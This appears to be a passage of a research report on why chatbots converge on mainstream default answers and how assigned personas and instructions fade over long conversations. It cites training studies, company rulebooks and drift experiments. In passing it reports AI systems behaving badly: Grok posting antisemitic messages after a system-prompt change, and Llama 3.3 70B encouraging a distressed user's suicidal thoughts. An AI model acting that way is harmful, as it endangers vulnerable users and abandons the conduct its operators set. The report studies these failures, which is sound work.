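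In a typical document of 70 sentences, this leaves 14. Two readers shared about 4.1 of their 14 choices, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7. Much of this overlap arises because both readers and models tend to choose sentences of a certain length from certain parts of a document. The readers shared 0.6 more sentences than position and length would predict, and the two models shared 2.8 more. These two models agreed unusually often. The median excess across all 153 pairs of models was 1.3 sentences, and the smallest models agreed with each other no more than readers did.

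The comparison also put the readers at a disadvantage, because a model's 14 sentences were its top choices, while a reader who had highlighted 20 supplied a random 14 of them. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe treated the models' choices in the same way, the gap between the close pair and the readers fell by half, though the models still agreed about three times as much as the readers did.

No model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. Readers barely agreed with each other, so there was little human consensus for the models to follow. The models did settle on a common answer, but they had all been given the same task, and the readers had been given none. Asking a model to predict what a reader would highlight, instead of asking what was important, changed its choices far more than rewording the original request did, but brought them no closer to what readers had highlighted.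 So part of what the models share may be an idea of what "important" means.

Default answers depart from consensus in a different way when users ask for advice. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models for their top five fields of study, industries to work in, startup sectors or investments, using 100 prompts that never mentioned AI. AI appeared in 88% of the lists from proprietary models and 75% of those from open models. When it appeared, its average rank was 1.2 for proprietary models and 1.8 for open ones. Proprietary models included AI in 99% of their lists of fields of study.

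These numbers don't prove a bias, since the researchers didn't compare the models with human advisers and AI may have been a sensible recommendation. Their salary test is more convincing because it has a right answer. Models estimated the pay for jobs with and without AI in the title, matched by occupation, location, industry and full-time status, and the researchers compared the estimates with real wage records. The proprietary models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 10 percentage points more than for the matched non-AI jobs, and the open models by 4 points more. The estimates depart from the facts but not necessarily from popular belief, since people who read the same hype about AI careers might overestimate the salaries too.

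When models answer surveys as invented people, they can lean toward socially acceptable answers. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models answer questions from a 2020 US election survey as 5,441 invented respondents, whose characteristics followed those of the real ones. For nine questions, the researchers marked the more socially acceptable answer, such as raising government spending to help people pay for health insurance. They then measured how much more the models leaned toward that answer than the real respondents did, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.12 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B. On a question with unordered options, 0.2 means the model chose the acceptable answer 20 percentage points more often than people did.

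The lean varied, and Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, supported gay marriage less often than the respondents had. On all nine questions, the socially acceptable answer was also the more left-leaning one, so the study can't fully separate a bias toward acceptable answers from a political one. Every prompt also described a respondent, including that person's party and ideology, so the answers aren't pure defaults. They show that a model can misrepresent the public's views even when the prompt specifies whose views to give.

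Part of the lean depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked what "this respondent" would think instead of "what do you think", and changed nothing else, the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini moved closer to those of real people.

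## Why training produces mainstream defaults

Chatbots from rival companies give the same answers more often than people do, and on economic policy those answers usually lean toward the majority view among economists. The shared defaults could come from the text that models learn to predict, from the examples and ratings that turn them into assistants, or from the rules that companies write for disputed questions. Hidden instructions and web pages added to the context with the user's question also contribute after training.

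### Predicting what people write

In the first stage of training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, checks the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability slightly. Over many similar passages, the model scores best when its probabilities match how often each continuation appears. Suppose 70% of passages about rent control go on to criticize it, and nothing earlier in a passage reveals whether criticism will follow. The model then scores best by giving criticism a probability of 70%.

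That favours the common view without making it universal. A model that had learned these invented proportions perfectly would still defend rent control in 30% of its replies at a temperature of 1. Prediction alone therefore doesn't easily explain why models asked for a tree say "oak" 95% of the time, and something else must be exaggerating the majority answer.

A low temperature directly favors mainstream answers, and the chat format may too. A plain question followed by a patient, courteous answer looks more like a textbook or an FAQ page, where mainstream positions dominate, than like a campaign leaflet or a landlords' newsletter, which takes sides. If a model infers what kind of document it is reading, as Xie and colleagues proposed, the format alone would make the textbook answer more likely.

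In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) had three small base models complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions varied a good deal, with images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. The effect was weaker on other topics. For nostalgia, the most common image appeared in 16 to 31% of completions, depending on the model.

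Examples in the context had a similar effect. After three well-known metaphors, 82% of the completions about time used a river and 17% a thief. After three less conventional ones, only 27% used a river, and most of the rest were spread across 26 other images. So the base model gave a conventional answer when the surrounding text was conventional, as one would expect from a program that predicts how a document continues.

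Fortier and colleagues conclude that the uniformity of chatbots is already latent in base models and that later training reveals it. But the web now contains a lot of chatbot output, so a recent base model was probably trained on many replies that begin much like "Sure! Happy to help." The researchers suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others because its training text may have included more material in this style. Some of what looks like a preference learned from human writing could therefore be copied from the output of earlier chatbots.

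It is also unclear why chatbots choose one image over others. Fortier and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which frequency in the training text alone could not predict the favourites. They give no figures, but Parikh's census of one-word answers suggests the same thing.

### What instruction tuning adds

Fortier and colleagues studied two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, to find out at which stage of training replies become alike. The developers of these models release a copy after each stage. Fortier and colleagues gave every copy 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 replies to each request, and measured how similar those replies were on the scale Jiang and colleagues used.

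| Average similarity of replies to the same request | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Most of the similarity among replies is already present after instruction tuning, before the model is rewarded for replies that raters prefer. The requests that drew the most uniform replies at that stage also drew the most uniform replies later.

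The table is less conclusive for Tulu than for OLMo. Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies to the same request have a median similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. If that baseline applies to these 100 requests, the Tulu models may have been fairly varied after instruction tuning and lost much of that variety in preference training. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the researchers left out base models, which need specially written prompts.

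Fortier and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment to test whether instruction tuning can create a favourite metaphor or only strengthen an existing one. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 ordinary requests with replies, plus 30 metaphors that taught it the format "X is a ...". None of the 30 was about the five topics they planned to test. The trained model still had clear favourites on four of the five: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its metaphors for hope were more varied.

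In separate training runs, they added a single metaphor for each topic. When the added metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image rose to between 48 and 92% of the outputs, and the average across topics rose from 39 to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1 to 12%. In the last run, the added metaphors used food. After training on "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", the model never compared time to a sandwich, and compared it to a river 48% of the time.

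The researchers overstate this result when they conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one, because they also found that the model adopted the sandwich metaphor once the training set contained five to seven copies of it. Even a single copy was shown to the model 14 times, since training went through the whole set 14 times. Implausible metaphors also affected the model's answers when it didn't adopt them. In a repeat of the experiment that updated all of the model's weights, the photograph's share of nostalgia metaphors fell from 79% to 32% after the model trained on a cupcake, even though it never produced the cupcake.

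Companies train on far more examples than this, and a few thousand that share a pattern can apparently establish a default. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno on chatbots' habit of writing stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse. They traced the habit to 3,053 stories in the later-stage training data of one open model. Thousands of careful, two-sided replies about politics in a company's training examples could presumably establish that style in the same way, however rare it is in ordinary writing.

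The metaphor experiments show how training can narrow a choice between equally good answers, but they can't show how much of a model's default position on policy comes from the same process. A river is no more correct a metaphor than a thief, so only habit favors one over the other. An answer about rent control can rest on evidence and arguments, and a model might oppose it because it has learned the economists' reasoning rather than because "no" is the usual next word.

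### What raters reward

Preference training offers a more explicit mechanism for exaggerating the majority. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts from psychological findings that people like what is familiar and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. If the people who rate chatbot replies have this tendency, which the paper calls typicality bias, they rate a reply higher for being ordinary.

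The researchers write the rating of a reply as

rating = true quality + α × log(original probability) + noise

The original probability is the base model's probability for the reply, which serves as a measure of how typical the reply is. The number α sets the size of the bonus and is zero if raters don't care about typicality.

Preference training then pursues two aims at once. It raises the expected rating, and it imposes a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the original model. The penalty keeps the model from collapsing into whatever odd text happens to score well. A standard result gives the best compromise between the two:

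new probability ∝ original probability × exp(rating ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so one still has to rescale the results to add up to 100%. Now put the formula for the rating into this one, leaving out the noise. The typicality bonus becomes exp(α × log(original probability) ÷ β), which is the original probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the original probability that is already there gives

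new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

If α is above zero, the power is above 1, which makes common replies more probable relative to rarer ones. Suppose three replies of equal quality have original probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%, and α equals β, so that the power is 2. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives about 78, 20 and 2%. The first reply gains 18 percentage points because it was already the most common, even though it is no better than the others.

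A power of 2 squares the odds. The invented 4 to 1 odds of an answer opposing rent control become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. The tenants' lawyer constraint divided the odds by 16, which was enough to reverse the original answer but would now only make the odds even. On this account, preference training makes the default more common and harder to shift, unless it also makes the model more responsive to instructions, as companies intend.

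#### Do raters really do this?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public collection of replies that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same request and had the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the reply with the higher probability under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both were highly statistically significant.

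However, two equally correct replies can differ in quality. A clumsy or disorganized one will be both less probable and less helpful than a clear one, so some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for good writing. The estimate also can't be put straight into the formula, because the researchers fitted it to probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. The HelpSteer test supports only the direction of the effect, and only for text. It did not test whether raters prefer mainstream opinions.

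That gap matters because the power acts on each separate reply, while a verdict can be worded in thousands of ways. Suppose that "yes" has 60% of the original probability, spread over six wordings with 10% each, and "no" has 40%, in two wordings with 20% each. Squaring gives 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for "yes" and 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 for "no". After rescaling, "no" has 57%, so the minority verdict becomes the more likely one because people tend to phrase it the same way. If typicality bias works as the formula describes, it favours stock phrasing, and it favours majority opinion only where the two coincide. This may partly explain why chatbots often say "there are arguments on both sides", which is a stock phrase.

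Collecting more ratings would not help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a program that learned people's preferences perfectly would learn this one too.

#### The alternatives are still in the model

A chatbot can still produce much of the variety missing from its usual replies. Zhang and colleagues asked a chatbot for a joke about coffee five times and got the same joke each time, but they got five different jokes when they asked for five along with the probability of each. Across their creative-writing tests, asking for several responses with probabilities made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When asked in this way to name US states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. Direct requests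 mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a more extreme version of the same split. When prompts required an even choice among several options, the models picked the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the odds in favour of that option were above a million to one, so even the highest temperature the companies allow would make no difference. The paper attributes this to training that teaches models to follow instructions.

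A user who wants to know what else a chatbot might have said can ask it for several answers and the probability of each. This method works, but that doesn't confirm that typicality bias narrowed the direct replies, because it would probably work whatever the cause.

#### Instruction tuning or preference training?

Researchers disagree about which training stage narrows answers most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* summarizes research by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. After training, for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the replies to each question all had the same meaning. These results contradict Fortier and colleagues' account, at least for the models involved.

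The training stage that reduces diversity most may differ between models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a comparison in which some model families lost most of their diversity in instruction tuning and others in preference training. The table above shows a milder difference of this kind, with preference training adding 0.03 to the similarity of OLMo's replies and about 0.09 to that of Tulu's. Narrowing is also not inevitable, since some models give more varied answers than the human answers they are supposed to match.

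The training stages also aren't fully separate. Companies often use existing models to write the examples for instruction tuning, and Fortier and colleagues cite evidence that the new model inherits the older model's lack of variety. If the older model had been through preference training, its raters' preferences would reach the new model one stage early and look like an effect of instruction tuning. Defaults could also spread this way from one company's models to another's, which would help explain why rival companies' models give such similar answers.

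Some of the lost variety was not useful. Fortier and colleagues cite work by Shypula and others in which preference-trained models did better than earlier versions once the measure of variety took quality into account. A base model's answers on rent control would vary more than a chatbot's partly because some of them would be wrong, off topic or unfinished.

### Rules that companies write

The mechanisms described so far work without anyone deciding what a chatbot should think. Companies also make such decisions and publish some of them.

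Anthropic trains its models using *Claude's Constitution*, a long document written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, and issued a new version in January 2026. The document says Claude should not volunteer political opinions by default, should use neutral terms, and should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Claude should present several perspectives in "cases where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", but stay factually accurate on politically sensitive topics. The document also classes "deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy" as a breach of honesty.

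Claude may simply state the consensus where one exists, and should otherwise set out the sides. Rent control shows how much this leaves to the model's judgement. Whether a cap reduces construction is an empirical question, but accounts differ on how far economists agree. There is no consensus on the moral question of whether current tenants should count for more than future ones. A reply that followed the rules could report the likely effects on supply and decline to give a verdict, which is roughly what a mainstream answer looks like.

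In the rules, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when that is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and want it to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". They also worry that a chatbot that talks to so many people could make people's views more alike. If Claude's defaults still stay close to expert opinion, that could be because expert opinion usually has the better evidence, or because other parts of Claude's training influence it more than these passages do.

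According to one passage, Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can always ask that question separately. Similarly, a persuasive essay written on request doesn't count as Claude's sincere opinion. When a user gets one answer inside a framework and a more sceptical one outside it, Claude is behaving as the company intended.

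OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. One version, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, has a section called "Assume an objective point of view" that calls for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". Most ways of deciding which viewpoints are significant and which sources are reliable will favour universities, official statistics and established newspapers, so a fringe view can fail both tests even if it is correct. OpenAI also sometimes specifies the answer itself. Its example reply to the question "Do Black lives matter?" is an unequivocal yes.

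Others can change these defaults. When OpenAI presented the revised rules in February 2025, it said that models rank the company's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and that users and developers can override most of the guidelines. Anthropic likewise allows businesses that build on Claude to change its political defaults within limits. The same model can therefore have one default on the company's own website and another in a newspaper's or campaign group's app.

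Companies have commercial reasons to prefer defaults that offend few people, and a chatbot that repeats a widely held view rarely attracts news coverage. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists "protecting it from legal and reputational harm" among the company's goals, and Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude to weigh political and reputational harm to Anthropic. Neither document gives avoiding such harm as a reason for mainstream answers.

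Outsiders can't easily establish how much the written rules change models' answers. Anthropic describes its document as shaping Claude's behaviour directly, but also warns that Claude may not always live up to it. In the test by Pradhan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave no verdict on policy, as one would expect from the rules. But Muse Glimmer, which isn't an Anthropic model, withheld its verdict about as often. This suggests either that the companies want similar behaviour despite their different rulebooks, or that something else in training produces it.

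### Instructions and web pages added after training

A company can also edit the system prompt to change a default without retraining the model. The model reads the instructions in this prompt in every conversation, so they work like a constraint that the user didn't write and usually can't see.

The best-known case is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic messages on X and praising Hitler. xAI removed the line, but later mainly blamed a separate change to the code that passed instructions to Grok. That change added instructions to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. The company said the language model itself was not the cause.

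According to xAI, a few sentences of context changed a chatbot's replies from ordinary to extremist, and the company deleted those sentences as part of the fix. The episode is weak evidence of how large such effects are on ordinary questions. The public saw the worst posts, and many of them were replies to provocative users whose tone the bot had instructions to copy. xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, in the same week, so a comparison of Grok's answers from early and late July would measure the effects of both changes together.

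Controlled experiments partly fill this gap. In the trolley study by Ding and colleagues, changing only the system prompt shifted the verdicts substantially. However, those prompts explicitly named a philosophy, while companies' instructions about politics are usually milder.

The effect of a real system prompt is difficult to isolate, as in Anthropic's work on Claude. Fortune (2025) reported that the company rewrote Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and also trained Claude to avoid swaying users on high-stakes political questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored 94% for even-handedness in Anthropic's own evaluation. Because this single score came after both changes, it can't be used to separate their effects.

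Web search similarly adds text to the context. The chatbot queries a search engine, and the program gives the model passages from the results before it writes the answer. If a search about rent control returns an encyclopedia article, a news report on a poll of economists and a university's summary of the research, the model has three mainstream accounts in its context when it answers. Such material affects models' answers, though Shapira and colleagues found large differences in how readily models follow a credible source.

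Search should usually pull answers toward what established publications report, possibly even under a framing constraint. Someone who writes "use only price theory" with search switched on may get an answer that relies on empirical studies, because those studies are in the model's context. But search results can also include advocacy, and a loaded question can lead the model to search in loaded terms. This is a prediction based on how search works and how models treat sources. One could test it by asking the same model the same policy questions with search on and off.

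### How well the evidence supports each cause

For contested questions, the effect of instructions in the context has the strongest evidence, because researchers have changed the instructions while keeping the model the same and found that its verdicts changed. This effect explains how a default can change from one week to the next, but not why models lean toward the mainstream when the system prompt is empty, as the 105 models Parikh tested did when they kept naming oaks and hammers.

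The evidence points to training as the source of mainstream defaults, but mostly by analogy. Replies become more alike during training in many models, and base models already drift toward conventional metaphors when the surrounding text resembles a chatbot's reply. Raters' preference for typical text also looks real, although its size is uncertain and good writing may account for part of it. Applying these findings to policy answers is an inference, because nobody in these experiments asked a base model about rent control and tracked its verdict through each stage of training.

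The written rules are the hardest cause to assess. They describe defaults much like those of chatbots, but a company may write down behaviour that its models already show, and the public can't compare a model with an otherwise identical one trained under different rules.

An experiment on the open models could settle more of this. OLMo and Tulu are available in copies from every stage of training, and the Clark Center has published economists' votes on hundreds of propositions. Researchers could put each proposition to each copy many times to find the stage at which the economists' answer becomes the usual one. If the base model already gives that answer about as often as the finished chatbot, the default comes mainly from the human writing used in pretraining. If the answer becomes much more common during instruction tuning or preference training, researchers could next examine the examples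 and ratings used at that stage, which are also public for both model families.

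## How a constraint weakens while it is still in force

If a user asks a chatbot to answer as a tenants' lawyer and then talks to it about housing for an hour, the chatbot may be mentioning landlords' costs by the twentieth reply, even though the instruction is still in the context.

A constraint may weaken because the instruction makes up less and less of the context as the conversation grows. The model's own replies are also part of that context, and they probably work like the examples in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment. Each reply that sounds like a lawyer makes another one more likely, while each reply that sounds like an ordinary assistant makes a lawyer-like reply less likely. Because training has made the ordinary assistant's manner likely in almost any conversation, a reply that departs from the role will usually sound like that assistant.

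### The attention hypothesis

A language model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. For every new token, each of the network's many attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. If a head divided it evenly, an instruction of P tokens followed by t other tokens would receive

share = P / (P + t)

A 20-token instruction would get 10% of the weight in a context of 200 tokens, but only 0.1% in a context of 20,000.

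Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, proposed that falling attention of this kind causes instructions to fade. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To test one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a set question and used a short program to score the answer, for example by checking whether it was in French. Across 200 conversations, adherence to the system prompt fell substantially within eight rounds. The tested copy also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

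The researchers then tracked one attention head in a smaller Llama 2 model. Its attention to the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped when the partner's next message arrived, a different pattern from the one the formula predicts. Li and colleagues presented the link between attention and drift as a hypothesis because they had observed only that the two occurred together.

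*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) later supported part of this account. Xiang gave small open models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the model's internal states remained. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the length of the shared text and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. When α is 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter if the text is ten times as long. Adding extra attention to the prompt stopped the decay. In a separate test, it also made models follow instructions more closely, though they started to echo the instruction's wording. Xiang warns that attention weights alone are misleading, because some tokens attract a lot of weight without passing on any information about the prompt.

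The text after the two prompts was identical, so this experiment doesn't measure the effect of the replies that a prompt causes a model to write. In a real conversation, the lawyer's earlier replies are full of legal arguments for tenants, which can keep the model in the role after the original sentence has lost most of its direct influence. Earlier replies can also weaken the role. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* distinguishes dilution from "attention pollution", in which earlier mistakes interfere with later replies.

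Dilution is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an influence can fade even when it is reapplied at every token. *DIAL* (2026) presents a method for steering a model toward a chosen concept at each token it writes, so a longer conversation doesn't dilute the steering. The effect still weakened over ten turns, falling to a score of 0.75 in the last. A version trained on long contexts stayed between 1.33 and 1.49, which suggests that the weakening is partly due to a lack of training on long conversations.

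### Characters that fade over a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models in much longer conversations of more than 100 rounds. The system prompt gave each model a fictional character to play, such as the vampire Lestat or the computer HAL 9000. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes. In the other half, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one.

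As the conversations went on, the models stayed in character less, and their answers became more like those of the plain assistant, the same model with no character to play. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved from the character's profile toward the plain assistant's. Software that looks for distinctive word patterns found 41% fewer differences between the two sets of answers at the end than at the start. The models also refused more harmful requests, as the plain assistant did. The instruction was still in the models' context, because all the conversations fitted within their context limits.

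Chatbots drifted out of character faster when the user asked for help than when the user interviewed the character, even after the researchers allowed for differences in length, so dilution alone would not explain the gap. A likelier reason is that an interview with a vampire keeps producing vampire-like text, whereas a shortbread recipe reads much the same whoever writes it. If so, a chatbot playing the tenants' lawyer should stay in character longer in a conversation about evictions than in one that turns to spreadsheets.

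Larger models lost less of the character than smaller ones, but even the largest lost some.

### The default lock-in study

To show that a style is returning to the default, rather than just changing, researchers need to compare each reply with the default reply at the same point in the same conversation. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) designed the experiment in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* to make this comparison. They had a language model write the user's side of 100 conversations, each 100 turns long, with 25 each on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. They then collected 90,000 replies by running every script through DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash under three conditions: no style instruction, a system prompt asking for sarcasm, and a system prompt asking for a cold, machine-like manner.

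A judging model scored each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The sarcastic style's distance from the default is the average difference in scores for harmfulness, negative emotion and inappropriateness between a sarcastic reply and the default reply to the same message. The cold style's distance is calculated the same way from the scores for empathy and human-likeness.

| Style and model | Distance in early turns | Distance in late turns | Share lost |
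|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 58% |
| Sarcastic, GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 61% |
| Sarcastic, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 4% |
| Cold, DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 28% |
| Cold, GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 19% |
| Cold, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 15% |

Every style moved toward the default, but by different amounts. Two models lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of its sarcasm. The cold style faded in all three models. Reani and colleagues call this "affective default lock-in", meaning that users can't reliably opt out of a warm assistant. The name is too strong, since at least 72% of the cold style's distance from the default remained in the late turns.

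The default replies must also have become less warm over the conversation, since the gap between cold and default replies shrank by more than the cold replies warmed up. Judging by the published slopes, this cooling of the default replies accounts for roughly 30 to 40% of the decrease in the gap.

Convergence also depended on the subject. The cold style converged about twice as much in conversations about mental health as in those about finance or entertainment, while sarcasm converged most in finance. Companies may have trained models to be especially gentle with distressed users, but the distressed messages could also have drawn warmer replies.

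As the conversations grew, the program running them dropped old turns, including the early replies that had set the style, which may have sped up the fading. If the program had also dropped the system prompt, the result would show a missing instruction rather than a weak one, but Gemini's steady sarcasm makes that unlikely. The human-likeness scores, which make up half of the cold measure, matched human ratings only moderately well.

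The more important limitation is that the study measured the style of replies, not the opinions in them. Both style prompts included an instruction to keep giving sound advice, so a reply could lose all its sarcasm without changing its recommendation. The models tested were also much less capable than the strongest models of 2026.

### Does an assigned opinion fade as well?

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) comes closer to the lawyer's case. Ko and Geiping paired different models for 20-turn debates on controversial topics, assigning one to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. After every turn, each model answered a questionnaire about its own stance, with the debate so far in its context.

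Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move toward the neutral midpoint whichever side they were assigned. In some debates, a GPT model assigned to oppose the proposal came to support it, while Grok 4.1 kept a strong stance throughout. When the researchers assigned no sides and had each model talk to a copy of itself, the models settled at different levels, with Grok more supportive and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. Because a model's default stance is not always neutral, a model that moves toward neutral is not always returning to its default.

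An assigned opinion can evidently weaken while the instruction is still in force. But each debater was also reading an opponent's arguments, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction lost its effect or the opponent was persuasive. A chatbot told to act as a lawyer might shift its position less if the user asks follow-up questions without arguing back.

### When the default itself moves

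So far, this report has described the default as the position that answers return to. A long conversation can also move a model away from its default, even when the user has imposed no constraint.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models while the models played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the models' normal behaviour to get a direction that measures how close a model is to its usual assistant character. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near that character, while emotional disclosures and questions that pushed a model to reflect on its own nature moved them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the activations could move along the measured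 direction reduced such replies. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant character.

The same cause could explain both this result and the seemingly conflicting one in the default lock-in study, in which cold replies became warmer in conversations about mental health. Emotional messages make emotional replies more likely, which moves a cold model closer to its default and can move a warm one past it.

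Opinions can change too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. After reading up to 80,000 words by a political author or figure, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political survey questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models did their own research on the same material, Grok 4 changed 10.8% and GPT-5 changed 1.7%, perhaps because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. Since GPT-5 changed so few answers after research, random variation probably explains little of its shift after reading.

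The answers generally moved toward the politics of the text, according to AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the study's first author. The specific arguments may matter less than the overall slant. In a smaller test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full text, and still changed 83 to 90% after the researchers blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest to the survey topics. But a long book contains many other sentences that bear indirectly on a topic, so the test doesn't rule out ordinary persuasion.

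Geng and colleagues also had models choose actions that implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. In persuasive conversations, the models' stated opinions shifted within the first few rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A model's actions can therefore reflect a shift that doesn't appear in its stated opinions.

According to the AIhub summary, more capable models often shift more. This may be compatible with the finding that larger models stay in character better. An instruction and a book are both parts of the context, so a model that makes better use of its context could follow the instruction more consistently and also be influenced more by the book.

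### Long coding sessions

If coding keeps models close to the assistant character, they should not drift from it during long programming sessions. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CONTEXTECHO* with 57 real sessions donated by programmers. They copied the context at various points and used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, leaving the original session undisturbed. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judging model scored from 0 to 3 how much each reply sounded like a standard assistant, which would typically say that it has no preferences.

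In the main comparison, 23 models received the same session of 1,242 user turns. Seventeen scored at least 0.3 points away from their own filler result, usually because they sounded less like an assistant. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 0.83 lower. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly changed.

Across all 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly, so it didn't build up with length as dilution would suggest. Coding tools regularly replace a long history with a summary to save space, but this did little to reset the model. The average change across 169 such summaries was only 0.03 points. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect to the real history, so the shift apparently depended on the context looking like real programming work.

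The size of the effect is uncertain. Five different judging models scored the wider collection and disagreed even about the average direction of the change, though they ranked the tested models similarly. In the main comparison, every model continued a session that Claude had written, so some of the shift may be imitation of Claude's style. Answering "Python" instead of disclaiming any preference is also hardly an error. A more practical failure appeared in tests without tools, where some Claude models stopped following a simple instruction to output a single command with no introduction.

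The result is compatible with *The Assistant Axis* because the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues found that models stay near the assistant character while coding. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding with personal questions, and in Lu and colleagues' study, questions about the model itself were among those that moved models furthest from that character.

### Which direction to expect

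These results fit the idea that answers move toward whatever the accumulated text makes likely, and follow the model's trained default where that text gives little guidance. No single study has tested this idea.

A constraint should therefore fade toward the default when it requires something unusual and the conversation then turns to ordinary tasks that don't need it. Answers are more likely to move away from the default when the conversation itself is one-sided or unusual, as with a long political book, a persistent opponent or an emotional crisis. Both shifts can happen at once. If a user assigns the lawyer role and then pastes in twenty reports from tenants' unions, the replies may stop sounding like a lawyer's while the verdict remains "yes".

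A constraint may weaken only up to a point. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' divergence from their goals levelled off in both rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, and that reminders lowered the level at which it settled.

### What repeating the instruction achieves

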